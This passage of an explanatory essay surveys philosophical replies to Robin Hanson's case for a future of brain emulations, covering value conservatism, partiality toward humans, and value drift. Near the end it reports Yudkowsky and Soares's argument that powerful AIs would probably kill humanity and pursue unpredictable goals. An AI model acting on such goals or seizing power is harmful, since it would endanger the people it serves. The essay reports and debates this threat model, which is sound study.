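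Cohen's principle helps critics answer the reversal test. Nebel applies it to Bostrom and Ord's example of human intelligence. Raising or lowering intelligence might damage something valuable that already exists, such as our way of life, which is a reason to keep today's level even if it is not the best possible. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reason may be weaker than the reasons for change. He also says he has not defended the principle against objections.

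Nebel also argues that people who think all our reasons come from our own preferences, as many economists do, have no good way to condemn status-quo bias. Giving people more information often leaves their preference for the status quo in place. Preferring something because it exists now is also no more arbitrary than preferring something because it is good for oneself, which hardly anyone calls irrational. Anyone who wanted to turn Hanson's remarks about attachment into a charge of irrationality would therefore need a theory of what is really worth wanting.

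*Question of Conservatism* (2008), a blog post about Cohen's idea, offers a simpler explanation of cases like Job's. Nobody wants to trade the people they love for better relationships with strangers, but perhaps only because love distorts our preferences in a fortunate way. If so, Cohen's principle would rest on a bias. This explanation works best for people and things we already love, and less well for a painting that someone has never seen but would still be sorry to see burned.

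*Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) gives another explanation, which is that a thing's history can be part of its value. A new painting may then be worth less than the old one even if it is more beautiful, and someone who simply wants the most valuable outcome could agree with Cohen about many of his examples. But on this view the history of human life is only one part of the total value, and enough happy ems could outweigh it.

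The large number of ems could be a problem for Cohen as well, since his bias is not absolute. In the earlier example, 8 billion humans had a total welfare of 400 billion, and a trillion ems at +1 had 1,000 billion. If we treat Cohen's bias, crudely, as a multiplier on the welfare of those who already exist, it would have to be more than 2.5 to favour keeping the humans over replacing them with ems, and more than 25 if there were ten trillion ems. Nebel doesn't think the value of preserving things adds up so simply, but anyone who allows that gains can outweigh losses has to say when they would.

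Cohen's principle also applies only when something valuable is lost. In the comparison Hanson made on LessWrong, biological humans live about as well as before and the ems are additional, so the ems would destroy little that is worth preserving. The principle would fully apply if biological humans died out. It would also apply if humans survived but some of their practices disappeared, such as skilled work that people once took pride in.

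Once ems existed, the principle would also favor preserving their world. Their clans, cities and customs would be valuable things too, and we would have a reason not to replace them with something better. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), Nebel distinguishes three explanations of the conservative intuition and prefers the "object-affecting" one, which bases our reasons on how our actions affect particular things. On any of the three, a critic can give a reason not to replace the human world with an em world without having to show that the em world would be worse.

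### Taking the side of humanity

Some critics would say they favour human beings in particular, not just whatever happens to exist. Bryan Caplan seems to be one of them, since he told Hanson that no number of ems could make up for human extinction. Caplan gave no argument for this, but the philosopher Bernard Williams had already made one in his essay "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006.

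Williams was answering philosophers such as Peter Singer, who compare favouring our own species to racism. He agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, because nothing is important to the universe. But humans are important to us, he argued, and we are the ones asking the question. He also rejected the comparison with racism. He said racists usually feel they must invent further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, while people openly offer "she's a human being" as a complete reason for helping someone.

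Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who studied us carefully and concluded that the universe would be better without us. A human who accepted their reasoning might feel obliged to help them. Williams thought we should ask that person which side they are on. A critic could ask the same of anyone who welcomed human extinction because ems would have more total welfare.

The comparison with racism is the weak point of this argument. A racist who gave skin colour as his complete reason, instead of inventing excuses, would be more honest but no better. Williams may be right that loyalty needs no further reason, but we still need some way to tell acceptable loyalties from vicious ones. Loyalty also has limits. A father may spend more on his own children than on others, but he may not rob other children to do it. Similarly, partiality might allow humans to refuse to create ems, but not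 to enslave ems who already existed.

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar gives a different defence in *Humanity's End* (2010), where his opponents include Bostrom and James Hughes. He argues that an experience can be valuable for members of one species but not for members of another. He accepts modest enhancements, but thinks that raising our abilities far beyond the human range would make us lose things we are right to value as humans. A critic who uses this argument can admit that em life might be good for ems and still say that humans have no reason to want it for themselves or to see it replace their own lives.

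As Lantz paraphrases him, Hanson thinks some kinds of partiality serve a purpose and others don't. He asks us to imagine someone who opposes settling other planets because the settlers might grow rich and leave the people of Earth in a minority. Everyone's relatives are on Earth now, so keeping everyone here would not give this person's descendants an advantage over anyone else's. In Hanson's view, people who want to confine the future to human minds make the same mistake. Fans of *Star Trek* and fans of *Star Wars* could both gain from expanding into space, and likewise our present factions could all have successors among new kinds of minds.

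This reasoning would appeal to someone who wanted as many descendants as possible, but Williams was defending loyalty to human beings, which has a different aim. If a woman wants people like her neighbours to go on existing, telling her that *Star Trek* will still have fans does not address her concern.

Hanson could give a better reply, that ems are on our side. Williams's aliens had no human past, but an em would remember a human childhood, love particular people and laugh at the same jokes, and might well regard itself as human. Whether loyalty to humanity should include ems depends on what the loyalty is for. Loyalty to living bodies would exclude them, while loyalty to minds and relationships like ours would include the early ems but might stop including later ones as tweaks accumulated. Partiality therefore gives critics a reason to protect biological humans, but an uncertain reason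 to reject ems.

In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a related complaint, Hanson's claim that people who fear AI are "othering" it, or treating it as an alien enemy. Carlsmith points out that we are sometimes right to fear people for being different. If Bob differs from the rest of us in that he likes to murder, it makes sense to keep him away from the baby. We also have to draw moral lines, because we need to explain why someone may own a laptop but not a slave. But each line needs a reason that a fair person could examine. For ems, the best candidates are whether they are conscious and how they would treat others, and we can't determine either from the fact that they are made of silicon.

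### Whether human values would drift anyway

Hanson's point that human values have always changed is also a reply to anyone who wants our descendants to keep our values. If values will keep changing with or without ems, a critic who dreads the values of ems but not those of biological humans in the year 3000 is favouring one kind of descendant over another for no good reason.

In one of the conversations Lantz paraphrases, Hanson listed changes that ancient people would have hated. We no longer worship their gods or honour their family lines, we talk back to our elders, and we put romance ahead of duty to our families. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears that AI could destroy everything of value, replied that most ancient people would get over the shock, enjoy our long lives and good houses, and on reflection accept most of our attitudes. Someone who had worshipped Apollo for practical reasons,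 for example, could stop once the need was gone. Mowshowitz said he would mostly be content with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, because human societies seem to share something he approves of.

Hanson answered that people seldom change their values because of arguments and mostly go along with the world around them. He has similarly said that ems would inherit human flexibility and might become even more flexible if someone altered their brains directly.

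Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, partly agrees with Hanson. He doubts that anyone has ever had much control over the long-run future. New technology and economic pressures changed how the first farmers lived, for example, and many of their values changed as a result. They had not decided to become less equal or more willing to own slaves. Garfinkel guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. Another participant in the discussion objected that culture can matter a great deal without such changes, since far more people have been vegetarian in India than in China for centuries.

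But Garfinkel doesn't accept Hanson's main conclusion. He thinks human biology makes some values much more likely than others, and that AI systems need not share this tendency. People who worry about very different and very bad values therefore have reason to focus on AI. An accurate copy of a brain would include its built-in tendencies, so the values of early ems should drift no further than people's do. Once their makers could alter those tendencies, ems' values could drift as far as an AI's. Garfinkel also distinguishes whether we will have less control over the future from whether the future will be worse. Even if our ancestors had no more control than we do, the next change could still be worse than the last.

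Carlsmith thinks Hanson's point about drift is important and uncomfortable, but that it supports a conclusion Hanson doesn't want. If human values, left alone, would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to guide the values of later humans as well as those of ems or AIs, whose drift would be no less dangerous.

Hanson's side often asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that almost everyone is glad to have the values they ended up with. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that nobody had stopped us. A more useful question is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after careful thought. If we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake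 by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning drives most changes in values. If he is right, the Greeks might still be horrified by us after thinking it over, and their example would be a reason to be wary of such changes.

Hanson also thinks it would be unfair to restrict our descendants, who should be free to choose what they become, as we were. According to Lantz, he compares this to letting the computer engineers of 1960 decide what all later computers could be like. Carlsmith answers with a story about a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone could divert the boulder to another button and create Bill, a man with ordinary moral principles, instead. This would not brainwash Sally, because she would never have existed. Likewise, refusing to create ems would not wrong any em. But Carlsmith admits he is still uneasy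 about controlling what later people value, and thinks we should take that feeling seriously.

This dispute has continued within a wider argument about whether humanity should welcome AI successors. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that we can't predict what a trained mind will eventually want, and that powerful AIs would therefore probably kill us and create little of value. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that this argument would also apply to all our descendants, because selection and training will change them too. If we divided future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", the same reasoning would imply that we should prevent "them" from existing, whatever they were made of. He also doubts that joy is rare, that training tells us nothing about what a creature will want later, and that our influence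 ends early.

People have told Hanson that AIs would change faster than other descendants, or that human desires are less flexible. He replies that he doesn't see why calendar time should matter, and that culture already makes humans very flexible. Calendar time does matter to biological humans, who would have to live through the change at their own speed. Readers disagreed about flexibility when someone reposted the essay in January 2026. One thought it was predictable that evolved creatures would like ice cream, since it triggers responses that once helped them find good food. Another doubted that anyone could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries.

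Hanson's objection is sound against anyone who claims that every change in values is fatal, but it doesn't help him much against someone who thinks some changes are worse than others, because he thinks so too. In recent years he has warned about "cultural drift," meaning changes in values that leave a society less able to sustain itself, such as attitudes that lead to very low birth rates. He judges values partly by whether they help a society survive and grow. The em world would do well by that standard almost automatically, since competition would have selected its values, but a critic can fairly ask why survival and growth are a less provincial standard than freedom and fun.

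### Denying bias and defending partiality

The answers respond to Hanson's charge in different ways.

| Answer | Reply to Hanson's case for ems? | Response to the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong wants more freedom and fun | Yes | Denies bias |
| Alexander won't approve of future values in advance | Yes | Denies bias |
| Yudkowsky thinks value is fragile | No, he was writing about AI | Denies bias |
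| Alexander defends values he calls provincial | Yes | Accepts partiality |
| Cohen and Nebel want to keep valuable things that exist | No | Accept a bias and call it reasonable |
| Williams and Agar give special weight to human lives or human values | No | Accept partiality |

Critics who deny bias have to defend claims about the em world itself. If an early em city turned out to be full of curious, free and happy people who rarely regretted ending a copy, Armstrong would have to withdraw most of his objection, and Yudkowsky's readers would have less reason to worry. A critic who accepts partiality would not have to change her mind, because she never claimed that ems would be miserable. But she could not expect an em to share her view, or have a basis for calling the em world worse from an impartial point of view.

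A critic can honestly use both kinds of answer if she keeps them separate. She might say that em lives would probably go badly, and that she would want humans to survive even if em lives went well. Her loyalty to humans is not evidence that em lives would go badly, and learning that ems would be happy would give her no reason to stop wanting humans to survive.
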